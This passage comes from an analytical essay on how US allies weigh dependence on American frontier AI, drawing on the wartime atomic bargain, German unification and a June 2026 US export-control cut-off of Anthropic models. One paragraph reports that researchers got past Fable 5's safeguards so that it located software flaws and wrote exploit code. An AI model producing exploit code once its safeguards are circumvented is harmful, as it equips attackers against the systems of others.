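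That freedom also depends on the superpowers. AI Frontiers predicts that if both keep their best models for trusted partners, middle powers will have to pick a patron and show that they are indispensable and can keep secrets. If both treat AI as a product to sell, a country with a good source of revenue can buy from either. This is consistent with the table, because a second willing seller gives the country an outside option. The choice is more awkward if Washington restricts its models while Beijing gives away slightly weaker ones. An ally would then have to choose between expensive access to frontier models and cheaper models that make it dependent on China, and it might learn too late which capabilities it needed.

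### Could something else explain the same behaviour?

Japan might align with the American AI leader simply because it fears China. Under Walt's theory that would be balancing, while under the bargaining theory the same contracts might count as bandwagoning. Japan's alignment should change with China's behavior if fear of China is the main cause, and with the frontier premium and the quality of Japan's alternatives if the bargain over AI matters more.

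The two theories differ more clearly about an ally that trusts the leader. Such an ally has little reason to build a fallback on Walt's account, but may have good reason to on the bargaining account, because the leader's incentives will change even if its intentions are friendly now. An ally that invested in a fallback before the leader had done anything hostile would support the bargaining account. An ally that started only after the cut-off of June 2026 could have been reacting either to signs of hostility or to a reminder that promises are weak.

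Ideology can produce the same choices. A government that admires American technology companies may sign up on any terms, and one that objects to them on principle may build its own system even if the companies' promises were fully credible. If a country changes course after an election while its chips, suppliers and alternatives stay the same, ideology is the more likely explanation.

Domestic politics may also affect how quickly a country acts. Schweller describes Robert Kaufman's argument that democratic politics delayed and weakened the Western response to Hitler. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939. Kuik concludes that international conditions largely explain when states start or stop hedging, while domestic factors explain why they hedge in different ways. A shift in the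 AI leader's power might thus explain why two allies start building data centres in the same year, while a government's need for votes in a marginal constituency might explain where one of them builds.

Companies have their own interests in these choices. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of the AI start-ups thought the EU's AI Act would slow innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. If the EU relaxes its rules, it may appear to be accommodating the US when it is mostly responding to European firms. Companies can also lobby for independence, since a national AI developer gains from subsidies whether or not its model would be useful in a dispute.

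A government's spending is some evidence of its motives. Funding a domestic company's model could be hedging, balancing or ordinary industrial policy. Lobbying is a less likely explanation if the government pays to keep spare chips idle and makes its hospitals practise switching to a free foreign model, because no domestic company gains much from those measures.

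## What happened when allies bargained with a rising friend before?

In 1943 Britain gave up on building its own atomic bomb during the war and joined the American project in return for promises about what would happen afterwards. In 1989 Britain and France faced a West Germany that was about to absorb 16 million East Germans. In both cases the parties were friends, and the side losing ground had to decide what to ask for while it still had some influence. Both cases are therefore closer to an ally's bargain over AI than the wars studied in most of the literature, though applying the bargaining models to them is an inference.

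### Britain loses its lead

In the summer of 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible and might be ready within two years. The American programme was behind, and in October President Roosevelt suggested coordinating the two projects or running them jointly. Churchill did not reply until December. British officials doubted American security and feared the United States would turn isolationist after the war. Britain kept its project separate, passing up a merger when it had the most to offer.

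Britain lost its advantage within a year. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the responsible minister, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". But the heads of American war research had already decided they could manage without British help. In December Roosevelt agreed to share only what Britain could use during the war, and American officials stopped passing on details of plutonium and bomb design. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, and the Americans then cut off everything else.

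British officials estimated that building the bomb alone would take 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and that it would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe. They unanimously advised approaching the Americans again. By March 1943 the Americans had also changed their minds, because they thought a few British scientists could speed up parts of the work.

### What Roosevelt promised, and what Truman kept

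Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information freely, but exchanges about large plants would depend on later arrangements. Britain would receive only the post-war commercial benefits that the US president considered fair. At Hyde Park in September 1944, the two leaders added that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it.

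The wartime part was fairly sound by the tests for an acceptable deal. British scientists learned as they worked, four of them led groups at the Los Alamos laboratory, and Britain could have called them home. The post-war part depended on American goodwill, because the United States would no longer need those scientists.

Both promises were also secret. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park memorandum, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for one. Churchill's cover note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, explains that a trusted officer had flown out the photographed copy. The American original eventually turned up among a naval aide's papers, apparently misfiled because the project's code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like naval equipment.

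The Americans did obtain British consent before they bombed Japan. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with reactors to make plutonium. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic scientific information, according to Arneson's internal State Department history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated over raw materials, where they gained, but much less where Britain would gain. He also asked King to take a strong position on the statement, but King declined, according to the State Department (1946).

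In August 1946 the McMahon Act ended technical cooperation. British scientists still in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

Britain still had uranium to withhold. From July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain could not yet use much of its half, so it built up a stock of about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme ran short. Yet in January 1948 it let the United States have the Belgian Congo's entire output for two years. If that proved too little, the United States could have up to 2,547 tons of the British stock, about 80% of it. Britain also gave up its right of consent over the use of the bomb. In return it got an exchange of information in nine areas, within the limits of American law.

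Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told Congress that the terms on information were "heavily loaded in our favor". The British had arrived with orders not to ship any of their stock. By his account, they changed their minds after the Americans argued that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. He added that the Canadians had supported the American side in London. Lovett had good reason to make the result sound favorable to a sceptical committee, but the terms support his description. Britain controlled a real chokepoint but gave up most of that leverage because it relied on the United States for protection.

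### Power, Congress or spies?

The power shift is one explanation for the broken promise. Another is that Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised, and a third is that Soviet spies made sharing too risky. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | What the Americans refused | Did Congress's ignorance matter? | Did a spy case matter? |
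|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1942 | Plutonium and bomb design | No | No |
| April 1946 | Help with reactors | No, since Truman decided before the Act | Possibly, after arrests in Canada |
| August 1946 | Nearly all technical information | Yes, probably | Yes, probably |
| 1949–1950 | A wider agreement | No, since the committee knew by then | Yes |

The claim that Congress's ignorance was to blame comes mainly from Churchill, who made the Quebec terms public in April 1954. He told the Commons that he had shown McMahon the document two years earlier, and that McMahon had replied that there would have been no Act if the senators had seen it (Hansard, 1954). In public McMahon was more guarded. He confirmed that nobody had told his committee about the agreements and suggested that Congress might rethink the question. Attlee told the Commons that Truman's administration had been fully prepared to keep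 its word until the Senate stopped it.

Attlee's version is hard to reconcile with Truman's reply of April 1946, which came more than three months before the Act. Truman came under intense pressure to drop Britain's right of consent after Congress's atomic energy committee heard about the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, so knowing about the agreement did not make Congress more generous. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows Senator Millikin arguing that the United States "held all the aces" and should play them. Senator Hickenlooper found any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive". McMahon made his friendlier remarks in 1952, when Britain's approaching test of its own bomb gave him a new reason to be friendly.

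Spies cannot explain the refusals of 1942, because the Americans had not yet caught any, but they mattered more later. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Montreal, was exposed as a spy while Congress was considering the Act. In early 1950, during talks on a wider exchange, Klaus Fuchs of the wartime British team confessed to passing secrets to Moscow. Hewlett and Duncan's official American history, *Atomic Shield*, covers the end of those talks under the heading "Fuchs and failure".

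The power shift therefore seems to best explain why American officials wanted to hold back. They did so whenever they thought they no longer needed the British, and relented in 1943 when they found they still needed them. They also had a military worry that had little to do with bargaining. Arneson notes that they hesitated to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

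Congress mainly explains why the refusal lasted. A president can reverse executive policy in a day, but Eisenhower, who thought the Act a mistake, could not share weapon designs until Congress amended it. Patell and Guest would use laws to make American promises harder to break, but the Act made it harder to resume the cooperation America had promised. Secrecy also contributed, because a president faces no political backlash for breaking a promise that hardly anyone knows about.

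### Did Britain's own bomb bring the Americans back?

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. The scientists who had worked in America brought home much of the necessary expertise, with some gaps, such as how to work plutonium metal. Britain had received this expertise up front under the Quebec deal, and no later American government could take it back.

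Britain hoped the test would restore cooperation, but that hope soon faded. A month after the test, the United States exploded a hydrogen device, which left Britain years behind again. Britain's outside option had improved, but the Americans lost very little by letting Britain manage without their designs, so they had no reason to offer better terms.

By 1958 they had more to gain. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and later that month Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to seek a change in the law. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came in November, too late to have caused Eisenhower's decision, but it probably helped to persuade Congress. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. The two governments signed the Mutual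 Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. At technical meetings that summer, British scientists knew more than the Americans had expected, and Britain received information on nine American weapons.

Britain needed its own bomb to get the agreement, but the bomb alone was not enough. France tested one in 1960 and received nothing comparable. Britain also had a sympathetic American president, shared alarm over Sputnik, and scientists and officials in both countries who had wanted cooperation for years.

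Britain never recovered the right of consent it had held in 1943. A separate arrangement of June 1958, the subject of *A matter of joint decision*, set out how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. The Mutual Defence Agreement didn't make Britain independent either, since its nuclear force came to rely on American technology. But the agreement has lasted, and according to *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the two governments were amending it to stay in force indefinitely, although cooperation has fluctuated since 1958.

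Almost twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the renewed agreement, which is discouraging for an ally of an AI leader. An ally with an independent system may eventually get better terms, but it has to rely on that system until then.

### France and Britain face German unification

When the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, West Germany already had the strongest economy in Western Europe. Unification would raise its population from about 62 million to nearly 80 million, against about 57 million each in France and Britain. Britain and France had one formal way to obstruct unification. As victors in 1945, they still shared legal rights over Berlin and "Germany as a whole" with the Americans and the Soviets.

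On 28 November Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced a ten-point plan for unity without consulting Paris or London. Margaret Thatcher wanted to slow the process down because she thought East Germany should first become a working democracy, and that rapid unification might bring down the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. François Mitterrand shared some of her fears. According to the British record of their meeting in January 1990, he agreed that the Germans were behaving badly but told her that no force in Europe could stop unification. Official British documents published in 2009 show that her own Foreign Office worried she was isolating Britain for nothing.

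Attempts to delay German unification failed because those who wanted delay had no way to impose it. Around 2,000 East Germans a day were moving west in early 1990, and in March East Germans voted for parties that promised quick unity. The United States backed Kohl on condition that the united country stayed in NATO. Using the victors' legal rights to block unification would have caused a rupture with Bonn and Washington, and those rights would have been worthless if the East German state collapsed anyway. Thatcher later called her German policy an "unambiguous failure".

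The Soviet Union did better than Britain, at least in cash. It had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, and Kohl agreed to pay about 12 billion marks towards their stay, withdrawal and rehousing, and to lend another 3 billion interest-free. The contrast fits the prediction that a declining party gets an early payment if it has something the rising party needs, although the Soviet Union was an adversary and was desperately short of money.

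In the treaty of September 1990, the two German states also accepted limits on the united country's power. Germany confirmed the existing Polish border, renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and agreed to limit its armed forces to 370,000 troops. It has kept these promises. They resemble the bargains over power that Chadefaux describes, except that Germany had little wish to do what it renounced.

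### Was monetary union the price?

France wanted a European currency because the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, in practice set interest rates for much of Western Europe. France would have a vote in a joint central bank. At a summit in Strasbourg in December 1989, a month after the Wall opened, Kohl agreed to call a conference on monetary union before the end of 1990. The Maastricht Treaty followed in February 1992 and the euro in January 1999.

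Because of the timing, many writers see a trade in which Germany gave up the mark in return for French consent to unity. Kohl's words give this view some support. A few days after the Strasbourg summit, according to the West German record of their talk, he told the American secretary of state, James Baker, that the decision was against German interests but politically necessary, because Germany needed friends. Shortly before the summit, he had still been trying to put off setting a date.

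Other historians deny that there was a trade. European leaders had asked a committee under Jacques Delors to plan for monetary union in June 1988, well before anyone expected the Wall to fall. Andrew Moravcsik's history of European integration explains monetary union mainly by economic interests older than unification. Frédéric Bozo, who worked in the French archives, finds that Mitterrand never made his consent to unification depend on the currency. In his account, Mitterrand wanted to tie a united Germany into Europe.

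The evidence best supports a weaker claim, that German unification did not create the plan for monetary union but probably made Kohl more willing to set a date and less able to withdraw. Mitterrand had little to bargain with, because a French threat to veto unification would have been barely credible. He could still offer goodwill, which mattered to Kohl because he didn't want his neighbours to combine against him.

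Germany kept the promise after it had grown stronger, which makes the case interesting for the theory. The treaty set 1999 as the latest starting date for the euro, and once the euro existed, Germany no longer had a national currency policy it could use to exploit France. In that respect the treaty was rather like a foreclosure guarantee. But Germany also shaped the terms. The new central bank was as independent as the Bundesbank and had its seat in Frankfurt, so Germany gave up less by keeping the promise than France might have hoped. Kohl, who had made the promise, also stayed in office until 1998.

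Thatcher disliked monetary union at least as much as she disliked quick German unification, so she would never have wanted the French deal. That makes it hard to conclude that France won by settling and Britain lost by stalling.

### When the declining ally was the stronger one

In the 1980s the United States was the ally losing ground. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips and were taking a growing share of the car market. But Japan relied on the United States for its defence and much of its export income.

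Washington used that dependence to win economic concessions. Japan limited its car exports to the United States from 1981, and in 1985 it joined an agreement to push down the dollar, which made Japanese goods more expensive abroad. In 1986 it agreed to stop selling chips below cost and, in a secret side letter, acknowledged an American expectation that foreign firms would get a fifth of the Japanese chip market within five years. President Reagan judged in 1987 that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. By the end of 1992, the foreign share of the Japanese chip market had roughly doubled, to about a fifth.

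This was non-military preventive pressure between friends, and it won concessions. Whether it slowed Japan's rise is less clear. The collapse of Japanese share and land prices after 1989 probably did far more to slow it, and economists disagree about how much the stronger yen contributed to that boom and bust. South Korean firms also took much of the memory market that Japanese firms lost. Washington was pressing a country that it protected, so an American ally today, which relies on that protection, can't simply copy the method.

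### Bombs, territory and AI services

Three cases can't test a theory, especially if they were chosen because they seem to fit it. A different set of friendly power shifts might show less bargaining. For instance, the American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century without any grand agreement about what Britain would get in return. The outcomes of 1946 and 1990 also had several causes each, and nobody can check how the cases would have gone without Sputnik or Fuchs.

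The US government controlled atomic weapons, whereas private companies develop and sell AI. No American company in 1946 was losing sales because Britain could not buy plutonium, so nobody lobbied Congress on Britain's behalf for commercial reasons. AI developers do lose money when Washington shuts out an ally, which might make a law like the McMahon Act harder to pass or quicker to repeal. Atomic knowledge also became outdated more slowly than AI models do. What British scientists learned at Los Alamos in 1944 was still useful in 1952, but a government that obtained a copy of today's best model could not expect it to be competitive eight years later.

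Germany unified in October 1990, and everyone could then see how large it was. An AI leader's rise has no single date, and the ally may not know how far that rise has gone. France also had the European Community, in which Germany had a great deal to lose and a court could enforce the rules, whereas no comparable court can order Washington to grant an export licence.

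## How have the United States and its allies behaved in 2025 and 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government began requiring an export licence for two American AI models, and allies lost access overnight. It dropped the requirement 18 days later. The episode resembles the broken promise described in the theory, except that the offer of access came from a company, and the published record contains no matching promise from the US government. Most allies have since signed more agreements with the United States and spent fairly modest sums on alternatives.

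### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software security flaws, so that they could repair their systems. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but each organisation first had to meet its security requirements. The announcement doesn't name the countries, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. Anthropic also offered the EU access in early June after weeks of talks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

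A week later Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few organisations in the programme.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic announces wider foreign access to Mythos Preview. President Trump signs an order on voluntary government testing of new models |
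| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts more than 100 American institutions for Mythos 5. OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

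The Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. These should have included Mythos Preview, the subject of the offer ten days before the letter, but Chatham House reports that the EU lost its access to Mythos anyway.

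American users regained access to Mythos 5 first. The exemptions of 26 June covered the listed American institutions and their foreign employees, but no foreign organisations, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 with Washington, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

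### The law and the stated reason

Export controls are an unusual tool for a service that runs on American servers. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

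The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Washington then lifted the controls.

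It is unclear whether the department had the authority to do this. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it said that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may lack that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter. An American court could therefore give allies some indirect protection, but the withdrawal may make the case moot, and Congress could still pass the bill.

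### Did Washington break a promise?

Several facts fit the idea of a commitment problem. Foreign organisations had an offer of access, then lost it without warning under a procedure nobody had agreed on. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to release the model, a person close to the company told Reuters. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI was still asking for a "repeatable process" for releasing models. Lutnick also reserved the department's right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its side of the settlement (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

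But a company can't commit its government. Although Anthropic consulted officials before making the offer of 2 June, its announcement contains no US government commitment to any ally. Such a commitment would have named the countries covered, the grounds for suspension and a notice period. In June the G7 governments discussed something closer to that, a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the strongest models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Allies were not party to the settlement that ended the cut-off, in which Anthropic promised Washington that it would look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity.

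The timing also fits the theory poorly. In the bargaining models, a leader breaks its promise because it has grown stronger and can gain by doing so. American power over Canada or Japan hardly changed between 2 and 12 June, although the release of two stronger models may have made officials more cautious. None of these accounts describes a demand that allies had to meet before they regained access. The ban also undermined Washington's own policy of encouraging other countries to buy American AI, as Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

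The letter applied only to foreign nationals, and American users lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Their loss of access is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Washington was not singling out foreigners. But the government may have singled out foreigners simply because it was using export law, which doesn't cover Americans at home. The exemptions of 26 June are more revealing, because once officials could choose who got Mythos 5, they started with American institutions and left allied ones waiting.

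Officials may also have been angry with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the quarrel with Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

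Semafor reports that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners with close ties to China, apparently including a telecoms company in South Korea, a US ally. If that worry influenced the decision, an ally's access already depends partly on its firms' relations with Beijing, as Leicht expected for the most restricted models.

The most likely explanation is therefore that security was the main reason for the cut-off and the dispute with Anthropic made it harsher or quicker. An ally should still change its plans. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that Washington means to use access as leverage. It thinks a government with that aim has a 50% chance of cutting off a model in a given year, and any other government a 25% chance. The cut-off alone should raise its estimate to 33%. Suppose it also thinks that a government seeking leverage has an 80% chance of demanding something before restoring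 access, and any other government a 10% chance. If Washington demanded nothing, the ally's estimate should fall from 33% to 10%.

The ally can thus become less worried about American motives and more worried about interruptions. A hospital that loses its diagnostic software for 18 days suffers the same harm even if the cause was a dispute over safeguards. The ally therefore has a reason to keep a fallback that works during an outage, but little reason to spend $500 billion on a rival model.

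### Signing up with the leader

Allies signed technology agreements with the United States well before the cut-off. Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed theirs in October. All three are memorandums of cooperation that neither side can enforce.

The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June 2026. France had initially opposed joining, according to Brookings. Japan and South Korea were already members. Allies thus promised to help secure the supply of chips and minerals for American AI while Washington's export controls were denying them the latest models, a contrast that Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) also draws.

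On 15 November, the United States and nine other countries, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task and to set up working groups. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". That wording does not guarantee anyone access to a particular model, and access to frontier models is not the stated subject of any of the five proposed working groups.

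The declaration also requires little of allies so far. It contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export restrictions, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week. Some EU members feared that Washington's broad rules would limit their freedom to regulate technology.

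The EU is separately negotiating a technology dialogue with Washington that should cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. In early July its delegation was still working out how often the two sides would meet and at what level. A Commission spokesman told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". He also said the EU wanted access to Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Having a second American supplier helps the EU if the first raises its prices, but helps much less if Washington restricts access, and Washington had just asked OpenAI to restrict its next model too.

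Some partners want a say in the rules as well as access. An Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed. That would address the missing procedure but leave the final decision to Washington.

Members of Pax Silica may eventually have to choose between it and other AI initiatives. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" was addressed to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica, according to Brookings. But the draft doesn't name China, so it could also cover allies' own projects. If Washington sends it, allies' replies will show how much they value those projects.

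### Building at home

National AI programmes also started before June 2026. In February 2025 the EU said it wanted to raise €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. South Korea is funding groups of domestic companies that compete to build its models. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026, though Brookings judges that they don't match the best American and Chinese ones. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra.

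Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to invest, according to Particle.news' *UK Pitches Sovereign AI With Middle‑Power Allies Ahead of June Hardware Plan*. The government has also set aside £100 million for new kinds of AI hardware and another £100 million to buy chips for public data centres. The unit works like a venture capital firm, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge, and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. The investment may be good industrial policy, but Isomorphic grew out of Google's parent, Alphabet, and backing it would do little to keep ministries running if Washington cut off American models.

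Most of these programmes began before the cut-off, which suggests that allies were worried about the leader's future incentives and not just reacting to hostility. But the United States introduced tiered limits on chip exports in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris a month later, so even the early programmes had some provocation.

The cut-off doesn't seem to have led Europe to commit more public money. When the European Commission invited bids for the gigafactories on 30 July, it offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings describes this as a smaller public commitment than the one made in 2025. But European allies did complain loudly before July's NATO summit in Ankara. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*,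 they were demanding access while building their own defence AI, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch".

### Working together without Washington

Mark Carney had argued for cooperation among middle powers at Davos on 20 January 2026, almost five months before the cut-off. He wanted different coalitions for different problems, formed by "partners who share enough common ground to act together" (quoted in Hague, 2026). On AI, he said only that Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Washington was threatening European allies with tariffs over Greenland at the time, so AI was only a small part of his reason for urging cooperation.

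By October, 20 countries and the EU had issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier AI models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action" but also a possible sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it.

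Britain did not sign the joint statement, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead efforts towards a global agreement. He hopes to conclude an AI pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The pact would need approval from both the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises Politico's reporting. The need for approval would let the AI leader refuse any terms that would restrain its own companies.

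On 9 November President Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, for a Paris call on AI safety. The companies agreed to report known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement set out no timetable or penalties. The governments' text, published as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), says AI should be safe and "widely available to all". An ally that fears another cut-off would want wide availability at least as much as safety.

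Britain and Norway made a more practical agreement three days later. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, they will explore shared computing infrastructure, defence systems that use AI, and closer cooperation between their AI testing bodies. Norway's clean energy complements Britain's expertise in AI security. But ministers committed only to exploring these projects, and the statement describes no shared frontier model.

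### Which predictions held?

| Conduct | Closest response | Other plausible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Technology deals, Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Bandwagoning | Protection against Chinese control of minerals |
| National models, chips and computing centres | Hedging | Jobs and industrial policy |
| Cooperation between Britain and Norway | Hedging, perhaps the start of balancing | Ordinary defence cooperation between neighbours |
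| The 20-country statement and the Paris call | Weak diplomatic pressure | Fear of accidents and misuse |

The theory was most accurate about bandwagoning. It predicts that an ally with poor alternatives will join the leader even if it distrusts the leader's promises, and the EU signed up to Pax Silica in the weeks when it had most reason for distrust. But fear of China may explain the decision equally well, because Pax Silica offers some protection against Chinese pressure over minerals. Europe would want that protection even if American AI companies were perfectly reliable.

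The behavior of countries that control important supplies is harder to explain. The theory predicts that Japan and South Korea would ask for something lasting in return for their support, such as chips or guaranteed notice before any cut-off, but the published texts don't show that they got it. They may have received other benefits in private, or they may depend too much on American protection to bargain hard. A simpler explanation is that they have not given up much. As long as the San Francisco Declaration imposes no common export controls, Japan and South Korea can still withhold their cooperation later. If the working groups propose binding rules, the two countries' response will be a better test of the theory.

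Hedging is widespread, as the theory predicts when allies are uncertain and alternatives are easy to pursue. In the week leading up to its signature in San Francisco, Britain also took part in the Paris meeting and reached its agreement with Norway. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments will join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments that want alternatives to the largest American developers, so he has a commercial reason to describe their plans this way.

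The modest spending is harder to explain with the theory. A sudden cut-off should have made a fallback more valuable, but the EU's offer to gigafactory builders fell short of its earlier ambition. Perhaps officials concluded that the danger was small because access was quickly restored, or perhaps they are slow to act. In Carnegie's terms, European governments are spending as if Chokepoint World were unlikely. Their budgets alone are not enough to tell whether they have judged this carefully or are putting off an expensive decision.

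Allies have done very little balancing. Carney's speech and Solomon's call for coalitions describe balancing, but allies have not followed with joint funding on the scale needed for a frontier model. This fits the prediction that most allies won't balance unless they expect a large and lasting loss and can rely on partners to pay their share.

The allies have applied even less pressure. The 20 countries asked for controls on frontier models but announced no penalty for refusing. The EU has insisted on keeping its own laws, which defends its existing policy but puts no new condition on Washington. No ally publicly threatened to withhold chipmaking equipment, electricity or market access in response to the cut-off. The theory predicts such restraint from countries with little to withhold. It can explain the restraint of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea only if American retaliation would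 hurt them too much, or if losing two AI models for three weeks was too small a loss to justify the risk.
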